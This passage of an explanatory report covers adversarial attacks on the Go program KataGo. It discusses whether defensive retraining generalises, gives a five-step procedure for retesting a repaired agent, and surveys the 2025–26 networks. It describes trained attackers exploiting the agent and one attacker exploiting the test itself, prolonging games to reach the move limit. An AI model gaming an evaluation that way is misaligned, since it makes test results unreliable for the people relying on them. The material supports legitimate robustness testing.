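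On the pessimistic reading, each defence failed to generalise and the increase in computation needed for an attack is temporary. Most of the 3,671 days of computation went into earlier attackers. Someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only another 293 days to beat the May 2024 network, which is 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The apparent narrowing may also have been partly chance. When Pelrine copied the attack with the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, even with the network using 4,096 visits.

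The evidence better supports the pessimistic reading for any claim about the worst case. After every repair, a new attacker won a large share of games, usually by a method that an amateur could stop. None of the defended programs met the standard for human robustness, and the strongest attackers won more often than the baseline for inference-compute robustness allows. The extra effort an attack requires after a repair still helps an operator who can limit how many games an attacker plays against the agent. Czempin and Gleave make this argument for agents available only through an online service with usage limits.

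Researchers still disagree about whether a developer could eventually train on enough attacks to cover all the variations. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 V100 days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Blocking a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. Tseng and colleagues propose finding ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training methods that let the agent learn more from each attack. They also suggest letting the agent update itself while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses. That could make the agent safer in use, but a test against a frozen copy would no longer measure the system that people face.

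### How to carry out the retest

These experiments suggest the following procedure after a repair:

1. Play the old attacker against the repaired agent to check that the repair blocks the known attack.
2. Freeze the repaired agent and train the old attacker further against it.
3. Train other attackers from different starting points, with several seeds if the budget allows.
4. Test the best attackers with the search settings used in deployment, and with more search.
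5. Play ordinary opponents again to see whether the agent has become weaker.

Steps 2 and 3 can find different weaknesses. The attacker that found the gift attack started from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to capture rings, but it did poorly at high visits. One of the two additional attackers against the nine-round defender had the same starting point and also did poorly at high visits. Most of the attackers that worked well at high visits started from a version that had already learned the cyclic attack. Copying the victim's weights did not speed up training in Go, where an attacker that started from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million training steps.

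The tester should also watch some games during training, because an attacker can learn to exploit flaws in the test instead of weaknesses in the agent. While learning to attack the December 2023 network, the gift attacker began prolonging games until they reached the move limit. The computer then scored an unfinished position, which might favour a player who was about to lose. Tseng and colleagues started counting such games as losses for the attacker, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and a larger penalty eliminated them.

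If the developer uses a new attacker to repair the agent, that attacker is no longer an independent test. The tester should then search for new opponents for the repaired version, using at least as much computation as the last successful search.

### KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve in ordinary play. Its training site announced a new large network on April 8, 2026, and called it "very strong". KataGo released transformer networks that summer. In *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported that its analysis improved significantly after it switched to the strongest of these.

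There appears to be no published test of the 2025 or 2026 networks against newly trained attackers, so their worst-case performance is unknown. The ratings on KataGo's site come from about two million games, but all the players were KataGo networks, which may share the same weaknesses. The cyclic attack beat the earlier transformer, so the switch to transformers is not evidence of safety. But that transformer was much weaker and had far less training than the new networks, so its failure does not prove that they are vulnerable.

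观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and protected his lead. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength when it gives a handicap. It does not show whether the new networks can withstand an attacker trained against them, which could use a completely different strategy.
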